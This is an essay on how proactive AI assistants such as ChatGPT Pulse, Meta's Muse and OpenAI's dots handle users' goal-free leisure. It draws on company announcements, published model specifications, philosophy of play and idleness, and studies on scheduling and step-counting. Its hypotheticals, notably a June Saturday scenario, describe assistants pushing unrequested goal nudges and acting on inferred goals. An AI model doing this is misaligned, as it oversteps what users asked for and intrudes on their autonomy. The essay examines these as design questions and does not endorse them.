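# How AI assistants should treat the goal-free parts of a user's life

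## What do AI assistants now do with a person's free time?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known AI assistant, in 2022, and for its first years it responded only when someone typed. Since 2025, OpenAI and Meta have released proactive assistants, which make suggestions or act without waiting for a prompt each time. Such an assistant keeps a record of its user's goals, looks through any messages and calendars the user has connected, and contacts the user when it has something to offer.

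People spend much of their lives on goal-free activities, which they do for their own sake, from habit or for no particular reason. They stroll, potter in the garden or play a song they already know. An assistant that has a list of someone's goals and can message that person at any hour could treat a free afternoon as a chance to advance one of those goals. At present, the company that builds the assistant mostly decides whether it should.

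### From answering to starting the conversation

OpenAI took the first large step on 25 September 2025, when it introduced Pulse for its highest-paying subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the software went through a subscriber's past chats, stored memory and feedback each night, researched whatever looked relevant, and showed the results in the morning as a small set of cards on the phone. A card might suggest a quick dinner for that evening or the next steps in training for a triathlon. If the user had connected a calendar, it might remind them to buy a birthday present. Each morning's set was finite, and cards the user did not save lapsed the same day. OpenAI contrasted this with products that keep people scrolling.

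Platformer's early column on the feature, *ChatGPT develops a Pulse*, still described it as a new feed to scroll and asked how often anyone would want a language model to contact them unprompted.

Pulse was meant to be more than a morning digest. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote that the real breakthrough would come when assistants understood people's goals and helped them along without waiting for a prompt. Pulse had found her new treatments for a health condition, which is plainly useful, but it had also recommended painting techniques for her art practice and weekend events for her family. By her favorable account, Pulse was making suggestions for hobbies and weekends as well as errands from the first week.

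OpenAI announced Pulse's retirement on 17 June 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026). Subscribers could still get something similar to its morning cards, but they now had to ask for it. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, gave them a sentence to type that would set up a daily digest. This looked like a brief step back towards an assistant that waits for instructions. By mid-August OpenAI was showing some paying users suggestions on ChatGPT's home page, drawn from their conversation history and connected tools, and two bigger launches came in September.

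On 8 September, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that people use through a chat window much like a text thread. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta designed it to be more proactive than a typical chatbot and to work for longer stretches. OpenAI followed on 29 September with "dots", agents that keep working between conversations on a cloud computer of their own. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* tell the user to give the dot a goal, connect the apps it needs and define what it can do alone. A month later, OpenAI began letting dots text some American subscribers unprompted with updates that "may be relevant".

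On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription, worldwide. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the reporter Sabrina Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that the launch was so restricted because the feature used a lot of computing power, and because a limited release would help both OpenAI and its users learn how people use it. The second reason matters here because these products reached the public before anyone had much experience of living with one.

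### How an assistant comes to hold a goal

The simplest way for an assistant to get a goal is for the user to tell it one. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, a person tells Muse about something they want to achieve, and Muse helps them draw up a personal plan, fits the plan to their time and resources, and then carries the work forward itself. This is a stated goal, so the user knows the assistant has it.

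An inferred goal is one the assistant attributes to the user from other evidence, which can be thin. Muse can act on details that a person mentioned only once, so someone who remarks in March that they ought to read more Russian novels could get a reading list in July. Assistants can also use evidence from outside the conversation. Social Media Today reported that Muse would connect to people's Facebook and Instagram profiles for extra context. ChatGPT can draw on health data, and since September 2026 new health connections have by default let it use that data when relevant without asking each time. OpenAI defended the default by saying that more than 70 per cent of its Health users had already chosen that setting.

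In Meta's best illustration of an inferred goal, a person saves a short cooking video on Instagram and Muse turns it into a grocery list. The list rests on a guess that the person means to cook the dish, which is often right. But people also save cooking videos because they like the kitchen, because a friend would find them funny, or because they vaguely intend to make the dish some day, and many are happy to leave it at that. A wrong guess here does almost no harm, since the person can ignore the list. But an assistant can turn almost anything a person looks at for leisure into a task in the same way, and can do so many times a day.

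Once the goal is in memory, the assistant plans how to reach it. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) reports that Muse breaks a larger goal into a plan, monitors progress, and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval. One of Meta's examples is a training plan that Muse adjusts as the rest of the person's life shifts. Such a plan takes in the rest of the week as well, so a cancelled dinner becomes a free slot for training.

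A promotional image in The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* shows a typical message from an assistant that contacts the user first, noting that Halloween is coming and offering to order costumes. The offer helps a parent who has no time, but it interrupts a family that enjoys spending October making costumes together. The assistant has no obvious way to tell the two households apart unless one of them has told it.

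The public evidence on how well these guesses work is mostly testimony that the companies selected. One student who tried Pulse had been talking to ChatGPT about arranging his time off during a grant period in Taiwan. The next day, Pulse showed him a card suggesting that he time his trips to the release of train tickets. He called it incredibly helpful and several logical steps ahead of where he had been. His experience supports unprompted help with leisure travel, but OpenAI also reported that many students in the same trial began to find Pulse useful only once they started telling it what they wanted to see. This suggests that its usefulness depended largely on stated wishes. The company also warned that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already finished.

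### What the user can turn down

All three products came with controls, some of which directly affect unprompted messages. Pulse users could request topics, mark cards with a thumb up or down, and delete their feedback history. Links to email and calendar stayed off until the user switched them on. Muse users can adjust how proactive the agent is, choose which apps it may see and how much it may do in each, and tell it to forget specific things. A dot's owner can pause it at any time, according to Thesis9's explainer *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026). The dot's profile page lists its current work and background checks, according to 男子ハック's Japanese guide *ChatGPTの常駐型AI「dots」、Plus会員へ世界展開* (2026).

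The strictest controls apply to actions with consequences. Muse and dots both ask before they send an email, and Muse asks before it buys anything. OpenAI has made dots ask less often about work the user has already authorised, which most people will probably welcome. Suggestions have no approval step, so the user can refuse a message saying that this would be a good afternoon for a run only after reading it.

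The proactivity dial and the pause button help, but they don't distinguish between parts of a person's life. Somebody may want an assistant to watch the electricity bill closely and say nothing about the guitar. They can tell it so, and a good assistant will comply, but they then depend on it to extend the instruction sensibly to the sketchbook, the crossword and the long bath, which they didn't think to list.

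### Baking with an agent

A month before Muse appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay on what he calls personal superintelligence, an agent that works round the clock for a person in every part of life. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, reported the passage that drew the most attention. Zuckerberg's agent monitors his sleep, watches him train and gives feedback. His eight-year-old daughter loves to bake, so each weekend the agent plans recipes for the two of them, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions while they bake.

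Osmonbekov put this to Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self. Turkle called it a dystopian view of the human future and asked what the AI was doing that a loving father couldn't do, or wouldn't want to do. She thought the plan would "delegate things that other people savor". She accepted that people must work out which tasks are burdensome enough to hand over. But she thought most parents were struggling to find a little more time with their children, and didn't want to give that time to a machine and then watch the machine.

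Turkle's objection is stronger against some of the things the agent does in that kitchen than others. Ordering flour is a chore for most people, and a father who skips the shop has more of Saturday left for his daughter. Choosing the recipe is less clear. Looking through a cookbook together and vetoing each other's choices may be half the pleasure, or the child may lose interest. The objection is strongest against the suggestions during the baking, because they add a third voice to the activity itself. Those suggestions are meant to make the biscuits better, so it is hard to see how they help if good biscuits were never the point of the morning.

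Zuckerberg could fairly reply that he is describing his own family, that he is in the room, and that his daughter apparently enjoys it. Turkle offered no evidence that families who bake this way enjoy each other less; she was commenting on an essay, and the product was not yet on sale. She does recognise that a single activity can be part burden and part pleasure. Which parts are pleasant also varies from person to person, and some people savour the shopping.

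### The time that chores take

The companies' main argument is that assistants can save people time on chores, and it is a good one. Simo noted that the wealthy have always had human assistants to manage their appointments, trips and shopping, while the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. She gave no source for the figure, which is per household, not per person. Still, if an assistant took over a quarter of that work, the household would gain about five hours a week, which anyone who values goal-free time should welcome.

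Some of the help AI assistants now offer is with chores that hardly anyone does for their own sake. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. Another dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a claim for the difference. The Japanese edition of the launch announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), promises that dots will give people back time and peace of mind, and Meta likewise says that Muse takes on work so that people can focus on what matters to them.

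The argument supports an assistant that does chores, but it doesn't cover what the assistant should do with the five hours it has saved. The products already do more than chores. OpenAI's list of everyday uses for a dot also includes getting a side business off the ground and continuing to look for customers as it grows. That is great for a user who wants a side business, but it means the same software both clears the afternoon and holds a list of things to put in it. When OpenAI introduced Pulse, it spoke of helping users make more progress "so you can get back to your life", which suggests that progress and life are separate. Yet the same announcement included triathlon training, which would take up some of the time users get back.

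### What the published rules ask

Two leading AI companies have published long statements of how they want their models to behave. These statements are the closest thing to a public standard, though they are not law and neither company claims that its models always follow them.

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) to train its assistant, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* says that when Claude helps someone, it should consider both what they want from the present exchange and the deeper aims behind the request, without assuming too much about what they "really" want. Claude should respect the user's right to make decisions about matters within their own life. It should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

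Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and then Claude can simply supply it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. On engagement, meaning how much people use a product as measured in clicks, minutes or return visits, Askell and Carlsmith observe that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests but harms them in the long term. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship does them good and not out of compulsion.

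These passages support different responses when nobody has asked for anything. Concern for long-term flourishing could favour a nudge to go running, as could the remark that supporting a person's growth reflects real care and the warning that unhelpfulness is never "trivially safe". Respect for the user's own decisions and the dislike of moralising favour silence. Askell and Carlsmith leave the balance to Claude's judgement, as they do in most of the document. Their examples in the passages on wellbeing and reliance are a programmer afraid of being fired, a person who wants code and a person who leans on Claude for emotional support. Those passages do not mention rest or leisure. It is also unclear how to apply their advice to free time, because it starts from what a person wants from a particular interaction, and on a free afternoon there is no interaction until the assistant begins one.

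OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the Spec commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. This is a serious commitment against intruding on free time by keeping people in the app. It does much less to prevent an assistant from intruding by sending them out of the app to do something worthwhile, because a suggestion to go for a run reduces time in the app and may well benefit the user.

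The Spec's guidance on side effects does little to rule out a friendly reminder either. OpenAI asks its models to keep actions in proportion to the objective, prefer reversible steps and avoid bad surprises, and a friendly reminder easily meets all three conditions. OpenAI also concedes that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or intent, and it lists "tracking intent over time" among the skills that will matter more as systems become more autonomous. It says the Spec describes the model and not the entire product, of which memory is a separate part. Whether a dot sends a text on a Saturday may therefore depend on product decisions that the Spec was never meant to settle.

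### A Saturday in June

Suppose a user tells an assistant in January that they want to run a half-marathon and learn Spanish that year. The assistant draws up a training plan and a lesson schedule, and the user is delighted. On a Saturday in June, the user's calendar is empty. They wander about town all morning without buying anything. After lunch they play the guitar, badly, as they have for years. Then they lie on the sofa and scroll through videos until dark.

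An assistant with access to the phone and a few connected apps could see most of this. During the walk it could point out that the weather is ideal for the long run in this week's plan. It could take the guitar as evidence of a third goal and offer ten minutes of daily exercises for cleaner chord changes. It could suggest swapping the videos for some in Spanish. Each message would be polite, easy to ignore and defensible as help with something the user wants or seems to want, but by evening the user would have received three hints that the day could have gone better.

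The assistant could also stay quiet until the user speaks to it, but that has drawbacks too. The user did ask for help in January, and meant it. If the race is in September and they have missed four long runs, a good friend who knew would say something. The user may also wake up on Sunday annoyed about the hours of videos and wish something had interrupted them, though they seem less likely to be annoyed about the walk.

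The assistant's record shows two goals, an empty calendar and an afternoon with no progress on either goal. From that record alone, the assistant cannot tell whether the user was resting, avoiding the training, quietly giving up on the race, or spending an ordinary Saturday. It also cannot tell whether the walk, the guitar and the videos were the same sort of thing to the user, and they may well not have been.

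## What makes part of a life goal-free?

An activity is goal-free if the person doesn't do it to reach a further result. Wandering about town, playing an old song on the guitar and scrolling through videos until dark all seem aimless. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a further result. The guitarist is trying to get to the end of the song, and the walker probably wants some fresh air. These are purposes of a sort, and the definition is useful only if it distinguishes them from a goal such as getting fit.

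### Building, seeing and walking home

Aristotle drew the oldest version of this distinction in *Metaphysics*, using verb tenses as the test. Someone looking at a thing has already seen it, but someone building a house has not yet built it, and someone learning has not yet learnt. Building aims at an end beyond itself and stops when that end is reached, whereas seeing contains its own end and so is complete at every moment. Burnyeat, in *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, argues that the passage does not fit the book around it, but Aristotle makes much the same distinction in *Nicomachean Ethics*.

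He groups walking with building because a walk goes from one place to another, and those two places make it the particular walk it is. That describes a walk to the station, but a person wandering about town may not be going anywhere in particular.

The MIT philosopher Kieran Setiya handles walking better in *Midlife* (2017), a book about the hollowness that successful people can feel in middle age. Ridge (2022) quotes his definitions in a review of the book. A "telic" activity, from the Greek word for a goal, aims at a final state in which it is finished, and an "atelic" activity has no such state. Walking home is telic because it ends when the walker gets home, whereas simply walking is atelic. Seeing friends is also atelic, since nobody ever completes it.

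The same walk can be goal-directed or goal-free. Setiya told MIT News, in *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, that most of what people do at any given time is "describable in both ways". He plans to keep writing philosophy articles, but for the sake of doing philosophy and not just to finish each one. An assistant with access to a phone's location can detect someone moving down the high street at three miles an hour, but that fits both walking to get somewhere and walking for its own sake.

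Setiya's distinction between activities that have an endpoint and those that don't explains why an assistant's help suits some activities so well. A shortcut helps a person walking home because it reduces the distance left to cover, but a person who is simply walking has no such distance to reduce. However, an activity without an endpoint can still serve a goal, as when somebody walks in circles round a park purely to lower their blood pressure. An activity with a definite endpoint can also be goal-free, since plenty of people who do jigsaws have no use for a finished one. Whether an activity is goal-free depends on why the person does it, and whether it has an endpoint is only a clue.

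### Goals inside games

Ridge says he would find purely atelic activities very boring, as others surely would. Many people fill their free time with goals, such as checkmating a friend, finishing a crossword or climbing a rock face. Bernard Suits, whose *The Grasshopper* (1978) is the classic philosophical book on games, explained how someone can try hard to achieve something they don't much want. In his short definition, playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

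Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, sets out Suits's fuller version. Every game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the rules, such as the ball passing through the hoop. Suits calls this the pre-lusory goal, from the Latin for play. The rules forbid the efficient ways of reaching it, so a basketball player may not use a ladder. Reaching it by permitted means is the lusory goal. Players accept both the goal and the inefficiency because together they make the activity possible. Marathon runners, for example, could take a taxi to the finishing line, but they don't particularly care about being there.

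Nguyen thinks this fails as a definition of all games, because some role-playing games seem to have no obstacles, but he keeps it as an account of one large kind of play. He separates two motives within that kind. In achievement play, a person wants to win for its own sake or for what winning brings. In striving play, a person takes on the wish to win for the sake of the struggle, and drops that wish when the game ends. A player can have both motives at once.

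His best evidence that striving play exists is his own racquetball. He and his wife took up the game for health and enjoyment, and he tries to beat her while they are on court. Suppose a professional offers free lessons to him alone. If he cared about winning itself, he should accept. But the lessons would spoil the matches by making them one-sided, so he could sensibly refuse. An assistant that had recorded "wants to win at racquetball" as a goal would book the lessons.

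Philosophers disagree even about whether making a game harder improves it. Thomas Hurka thinks games are valuable because they offer difficult achievements. As Nguyen presents this view, a harder game is better as long as people can still manage it. Nguyen replies that easy games have other attractions, such as a feeling of power and ease. I suspect each is right about some players. If so, knowing that someone plays chess isn't enough to tell whether they would like a stronger opponent.

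Striving play can still serve a purpose beyond the game, as racquetball served Nguyen's health. Camp, writing about Nguyen's account, notes that people regularly take up knitting, kickboxing or cooking for health or company. So we also need to distinguish results inside an activity from results outside it. A result is outside if the person could, in principle, get it without doing the activity. Fitness is outside racquetball because swimming also produces it, while winning at racquetball is inside because only someone who plays by the rules can win. An activity can have many inside goals and still be goal-free in the sense that matters here, as long as it serves no outside goal.

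### Idleness, and resting for Monday

Idleness seems to have no goals, even internal ones. Brian O'Connor, a philosopher at University College Dublin, defends it in *Idleness* (2018) against two centuries of mostly German critics. Piercey (2019), in a review of the book, quotes his description of idleness as a state of "noncompulsion and drift" with "no guiding purpose". Idle people aren't monitoring or overcoming themselves, but they aren't mentally blank either. Shippen (2018), in another review, quotes O'Connor as saying that idlers know what they are doing even if they have no overall end in view. Thoreau's mornings at Walden Pond are a good example. *In Defense of Idleness* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes his account of sitting in a sunny doorway from sunrise till noon and finding by evening that "nothing memorable is accomplished".

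O'Connor distinguishes this from time off. In The Philosopher's *Idleness and Society*, he says that leisure is respectable because it belongs to the world of work, letting workers come back refreshed. In The Irish Times' *Are humans losing the ability to be idle?*, he calls enriching, restorative free time a "domesticated" kind of idleness. In *Bertrand Russell's Idleness*, he says that even Russell's essay "In Praise of Idleness" was praising this domesticated kind, leisure that an educated public would spend on civilised pursuits.

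Shippen objects that this makes leisure sound more subordinate to work than it has to be. J. S. Russell (2022), in *Idleness as Play and Leisure*, agrees and points out that scholars of leisure usually call the restorative sort "recreation". Reed (2025), in *Why leisure matters for a good life, according to Aristotle*, explains that Aristotle himself saw leisure differently, as time to cultivate friendships and decide what kind of person to become, which is a serious purpose even if it has nothing to do with a job.

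Rest for the sake of work can fail in a way that rest for its own sake can't, though the two look the same to an observer. Someone who lies down on Sunday to be sharp on Monday has failed if they get up still tired, and an assistant could reasonably help them by silencing the phone or suggesting an earlier night. A person who lies down because the sofa is comfortable may also get up refreshed, but nothing has gone wrong if they don't.

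### What an empty record means

Four separate claims about a user's Saturday are easy to confuse: that the user made no progress on any stated goal, that the user had no goal, that the day was unproductive, and that it was worth little. The first does not imply any of the others.

People have many goals they never mention, so part of a user's life isn't goal-free just because they haven't stated a goal for it. A user who spends the day wandering round an unfamiliar town may be deciding whether to leave their partner and move there.

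Productivity is also a poor guide to whether part of a life is goal-free. A job-hunter who spends a week sending off ten applications and hears nothing back has been unproductive, but had a goal throughout. Someone who whittles a stick while talking to a friend may end up with a spoon without having set out to make one. O'Connor adds that people disagree about what counts as idle, and gives the example of philosophers sitting around reading books.

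J. S. Russell counts unhurried coffee, noodling on an instrument and looking at autumn leaves among the real goods of a human life. But he uses the term "alienated idleness" for when a person is idle because they are in prison, or bored with nothing to do, and this idleness is no good to them. So goal-free time can be either precious or miserable for the person who has it.

### Doesn't everything have a goal?

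A person who builds assistants might reply that no part of life is goal-free. The person out walking wants pleasure and the person on the sofa wants rest, so an assistant could help them get more of each. The first sentence of *Nicomachean Ethics* seems to support this, since Aristotle writes that every action and pursuit is thought to aim at some good. J. S. Russell similarly argues, against O'Connor, that idleness does have guiding purposes, including fun, solitude and companionship. He sits up in bed every evening just to be quiet for a while, and he thinks that being quiet is the purpose.

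Russell is probably right that almost every waking action has a goal, if a goal is anything a person could mention when asked why they are doing it. But Aristotle goes on to distinguish ends that are activities from ends that are products apart from the activities that produce them, and that difference decides whether there is anything to optimise.

Optimising means choosing actions because they raise a measure of progress toward a goal. This requires a goal that different actions could achieve, some better than others. If a person wants to get home, an assistant can compare the bus, the bicycle and a taxi. If they want to stroll, the bus is not an option. There is also no progress to measure, because the stroller is already doing what they want at the first step.

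Aristotle thought that treating strolling as one of many ways to produce pleasure, as the builder might, misunderstands pleasure. In his account, pleasure completes an activity, as bloom completes people in the prime of youth, and different activities have different pleasures. If he is right, the pleasure of playing a familiar song exists only in playing it, and an assistant that replaced the guitar with something more enjoyable would supply a different pleasure, not more of the same one. He also observed that a rival pleasure can destroy the one a person is already enjoying. People who love the flute, for example, cannot follow an argument once they overhear somebody playing. An attractive suggestion from an assistant halfway through a song could likewise destroy the pleasure of playing it.

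A hedonist doesn't have to accept any of this. If pleasure is one feeling that varies only in amount, then the song and the stroll are competing sources of it, and an assistant that knew the user well could rank them. People do sometimes choose this way, as when two friends pick whichever film sounds funnier. Aristotle's account also leaves room to improve these activities, because he held that the senses give most pleasure when they are in good condition and have the finest objects. A guitar sounds better in tune, and an assistant can help someone who asks for a quiet route by finding one.

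Even so, a person can want pleasure from a walk without wanting the most pleasant possible use of the hour. Most people are content with a walk that was merely nice. The hedonist must also show that everyone always wants the most pleasure possible, and neither Aristotle's opening sentence nor Russell's list of purposes supports that claim.

Nguyen tells a story about someone who does try to maximize his enjoyment. A friend's ten-year-old son was beating his father at Monopoly and loving it. Each time the father was about to go bankrupt, the boy gave him free cash so that he could ruin him again. This was an excellent strategy for maximizing the time he spent enjoyably winning. Nguyen finds it funny because the boy had missed how games work. Players become absorbed only if they forget, while playing, that they took up the goal for the sake of the struggle.

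One might answer that the assistant could do the remembering so that the player can forget. Game designers already do something like this when they choose goals and obstacles to produce a certain experience. An assistant that finds a well-matched chess opponent and then goes quiet helps in the same way. It becomes a problem if it interrupts the game to check how much the player is enjoying it.

### Hard cases

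A user training for a half-marathon has a stated goal, finishing the race, but can only achieve it by running. Most hobby runners are probably engaged in what Ridge calls impure striving play, in which the player values the end but adopts it at least partly for the sake of the activity. They would be disappointed not to finish, and they also like running. The assistant can therefore help with the goal, and a training plan is a sensible way to do so. But a revised plan that takes two minutes off the finishing time by moving every run to a treadmill could be worse for somebody who runs to be in the woods. The goal also gives the assistant no reason to interfere with the same user's morning stroll.

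Gardening can switch between having a goal and having none several times in an hour. J. S. Russell counts pottering in the garden as idleness but excludes raking the leaves, arguing that a task somebody has to do is not idle, however restful it feels. That seems too strict for deciding how an assistant should behave, because a person can want a clear lawn and still enjoy raking enough to decline the use of a neighbour's leaf blower. A frost warning will help anyone who wants their tomatoes to survive, but an assistant that offers an unrequested plan to improve the flower beds is assuming that the gardener was out there to improve them.

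Scrolling from habit or for no particular reason is goal-free, even if the person later regrets it. The regret does show that goal-free time can go badly, which is sometimes hard to recognise while it's happening. The reviewer in Public Books' *Idleness as Flourishing* describes sprawling on the couch at the end of the academic year, watching old comedy panel shows on a loop, and remarks that rapturous relaxation can be hard to distinguish from melancholy. If the person is scrolling to avoid a letter from the bank, the scrolling serves an outside purpose and isn't goal-free. If they tell the assistant that they want to stop losing afternoons this way, they have stated a goal about the scrolling itself. The assistant can help them scroll less without filling the afternoon with another goal, such as learning Spanish.

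A walk on doctor's orders may look like a stroll, but it has an outside goal, a healthier heart. If a pill had the same benefit, some patients would take it and stay at home. For them the walk is a treatment, and a reminder is as appropriate as it would be for tablets. Others would still go because, after a few months, they have come to enjoy walking by the river. The thirty minutes the doctor prescribed may still justify a reminder for them, but the extra time they spend by the river is goal-free. An assistant that originally recorded the walk as a health task could easily miss this change.

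Prayer is the hardest activity to classify as goal-free. J. S. Russell says that required religious practices are not idleness, for the same reason that work isn't. But a duty need not be a means to a further result. Someone who prays in thanks or in silence may want nothing beyond the prayer, and a believer who prays because their faith requires it might object to hearing it called a pastime or a method. They may well want an assistant to remind them of prayer times, but they are unlikely to want tips on getting through prayer faster. Meditation varies in a similar way. Russell notes that people often meditate to improve themselves, while O'Brien describes Hindu and Buddhist practices of sitting still and doing nothing.

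### A working test

Two questions are enough to sort most of these cases, as long as "outside result" still means something the person could in principle have without the activity, as it did for racquetball.

1. If the person already had every outside result of the activity, would they still do it?
2. If the activity brought no outside result, would they still do it?

If the answer to both questions is yes, the activity is goal-free. An assistant can help with a goal inside it when the person asks, as the runner did, but has no reason to look for a more efficient substitute. If both answers are no, the activity is a means to an end, and a faster or cheaper way is welcome. This is usually true of ordering flour and of brushing one's teeth, even though people brush from habit.

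A person who answers yes and then no cares about both the activity and its result. A vegetable grower might refuse a free weekly box of vegetables but stop digging if nothing ever grew. An assistant can help this grower get a better crop, as long as it leaves the digging to them.

Prayer for a sick friend can produce the reverse, a no followed by a yes. A believer wouldn't pray for the recovery of someone already well, yet might pray for a dying friend without expecting the prayer to change anything. The illness prompts that prayer, but the prayer isn't meant to cure it, so an assistant should treat the prayer as goal-free.

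The test doesn't measure how good an activity is for the person. The stroll and the regretted scrolling both get two yeses, and the difference is that the person wants to do less scrolling. The test also doesn't draw a sharp line. Russell thinks people "wander in and out" of idleness, and someone might give different answers about the guitar in different months.

Only the user can answer the questions with authority, so an assistant will sometimes have to ask. When the user was making plans in January, the assistant could have asked whether they wanted to get better at the guitar or just liked playing it, and noted the answer.

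## Does planning, measuring or improving leisure spoil it?

Suppose the assistant did ask in January, and the user replied that they just liked playing the guitar. The assistant might take them at their word and still try to help by scheduling guitar for three o'clock on Saturdays, counting the minutes, or congratulating the user on playing ten days in a row. Psychologists, and later marketing researchers, have been testing similar kinds of help since the early 1970s, and have often found that people like an activity slightly less once somebody schedules it, counts it or offers a prize for it.

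"Spoil" is too strong a word for most of these results. Researchers often report effect size as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, and most of the effects in these experiments are between the two.

### Counting steps and shapes

Jordan Etkin, a marketing professor at Duke University, ran six experiments for her paper *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016). *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes them. In the first, 105 students coloured in simple shapes for ten minutes. Some were told as they worked how many shapes they had finished. These students coloured more shapes than the others, but did so less creatively and enjoyed it less.

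Etkin then studied walking with 95 students. She offered one group a pedometer for the day, which all but four accepted, and told them to check it regularly. The other group wore pedometers with the display taped shut and believed they were only testing the fit. The students who could see their steps walked farther and enjoyed the walking less. When Etkin repeated the experiment with 100 people, she told some of them to look only if they wanted to, and 71 per cent later said they had looked regularly. Again, those who could see their steps walked farther and enjoyed it less, and they were also less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

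Etkin had 236 people read for eight minutes and then for another two without a page count. Those who had seen a count during the first eight minutes read less in the last two than those who hadn't. An assistant that counts a user's guitar practice might therefore get them to practice more while it is counting, but less after they switch the counting off.

Flora and Brown (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, object that Etkin paid her participants, that every activity except walking lasted ten minutes or less, and that individual scores in several experiments varied more than twice as much as the groups differed. The last objection is weak, because a spread of twice the difference means a d of 0.5, which is a respectable effect size in psychology. The other two are stronger. Nearly all the ratings of enjoyment and interest were around 4 or 5 on a seven-point scale, so the participants were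 mildly entertained by an assigned task, and colouring in shapes was not a long-standing hobby for any of them.

Flora and Brown instead surveyed 34 keen cyclists at a training camp in Mallorca and a triathlon club in Ohio. All but two used a bike computer. Asked whether it made cycling more enjoyable, the two groups averaged 4.9 and 6.0 out of 7, where 4 was neutral. Their answers deserve some weight because they had exercised for about 30 years on average and bought the devices with their own money. But the survey probably missed cyclists who found that the numbers ruined their rides, since they would have stopped using the computer or never gone to a training camp. Charitsis (2019), in *The quantification paradox*, notes that many people abandon activity trackers and reports that even active users had mixed feelings about how much fun tracking was.

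### Coffee at a quarter to seven

Selin Malkoc became interested in calendars after a trip home to Turkey. She had scheduled her reunions to fit everyone in, and soon heard herself saying "I have to go get lunch with my friend", she recalls in *How scheduling takes the fun out of free time* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2016). *The Calendar Mindset* (Tonietto and Malkoc, 2016) reports the 13 studies that followed.

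Most of these studies asked people to imagine a situation. In the first, 68 students looked at an invented calendar and pictured getting frozen yogurt with a friend. They had either arranged the outing two days earlier or decided on it after bumping into the friend. The arranged outing averaged 5.04 on a nine-point scale of how much it felt like a chore or a commitment, and the chance one averaged 3.44. An arrangement with a friend is a commitment, so part of this result is true by definition. But ratings of "chore" alone were also higher for the arranged outing, at 4.03 compared with 2.85. In further studies, scheduling made leisure feel more like work even when the calendar was empty, and when people planned the activity themselves or did it alone.

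In one of the two studies that used real leisure, 160 online workers each chose a funny ten-minute video. Those who watched it immediately rated their enjoyment at 5.83 out of 7, compared with 5.43 for those who scheduled it for a time in the next few days (Cohen's d of roughly 0.35). The wait itself could have reduced enjoyment, and 14 of the 97 people who scheduled a time never finished the study.

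The other experiment dealt with the problem of the wait. Tonietto and Malkoc gave 148 students revising for exams a ticket for free coffee and a biscuit later that day. Some picked an exact time, such as 6:45, and the rest could come at any time within a two-hour window. Those with an exact time rated the break 6.48 out of 9, compared with 7.57 for those with a window. The difference is large (d of about 0.8), but it comes from only the 54 students who turned up.

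The type of ticket also affected whether students turned up. About 49 per cent of those with an exact time came, compared with 26 per cent of those with a window. Exact times therefore led to nearly twice as many breaks per ticket, and these were still decent, though less enjoyable than the breaks students took within a window. An assistant choosing between the two would need to know whether a student was taking no breaks or not enjoying the ones they took.

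A rough plan seems to do little harm to leisure. When 163 students imagined another yogurt outing, their excitement averaged 4.92 if they had fixed a time, 5.28 if they had agreed to go at some point in a gap between commitments, and 5.42 if they went on impulse. The last two figures did not differ reliably. Setting only a start time still made an imagined game of Frisbee feel less free-flowing, so leaving the end open doesn't prevent the harm from scheduling.

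A timetable can also make a spontaneous outing feel more like work. Tonietto and Malkoc asked 201 people to imagine a trip to a forest preserve. When the trip was spontaneous, adding time slots for the activities and the picnic raised its "work" rating from 2.30 to 3.33. An assistant that sends an itinerary to a family heading for the woods would be doing much the same thing. Scheduling also made an imagined test drive feel more like work, but it made no reliable difference to an imagined chore, a car wash, so an assistant can probably book chores for exact times.

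Tonietto and Malkoc warn against applying their results to holidays of several days, to devoted fans who may love counting down to a fixed date, or to people with very little to do, for whom an appointment might be the best part of the week.

Tonietto has since studied the opposite case, when a plan falls through. Popular Science reports that she and her colleagues ran seven surveys with more than 2,300 people. According to NJBIZ (2026), an unexpectedly gained hour felt longer to people than an ordinary free hour, and they chose longer activities to fill it. An assistant that schedules a training run in place of a cancelled dinner, before the user has noticed the free time, might well take away the pleasant feeling of having extra time.

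### Cat videos and wasted time

An assistant could also affect leisure without scheduling or counting anything, by implying that the time had a better use. In *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment*, Tonietto, Malkoc and colleagues (2021) asked 153 students when leisure felt wasteful. The most common answer was when they were procrastinating, but 51 per cent ticked "When I have a goal I could be working towards". If the assistant interrupted a song with a message about the half-marathon, it would remind the user of such a goal.

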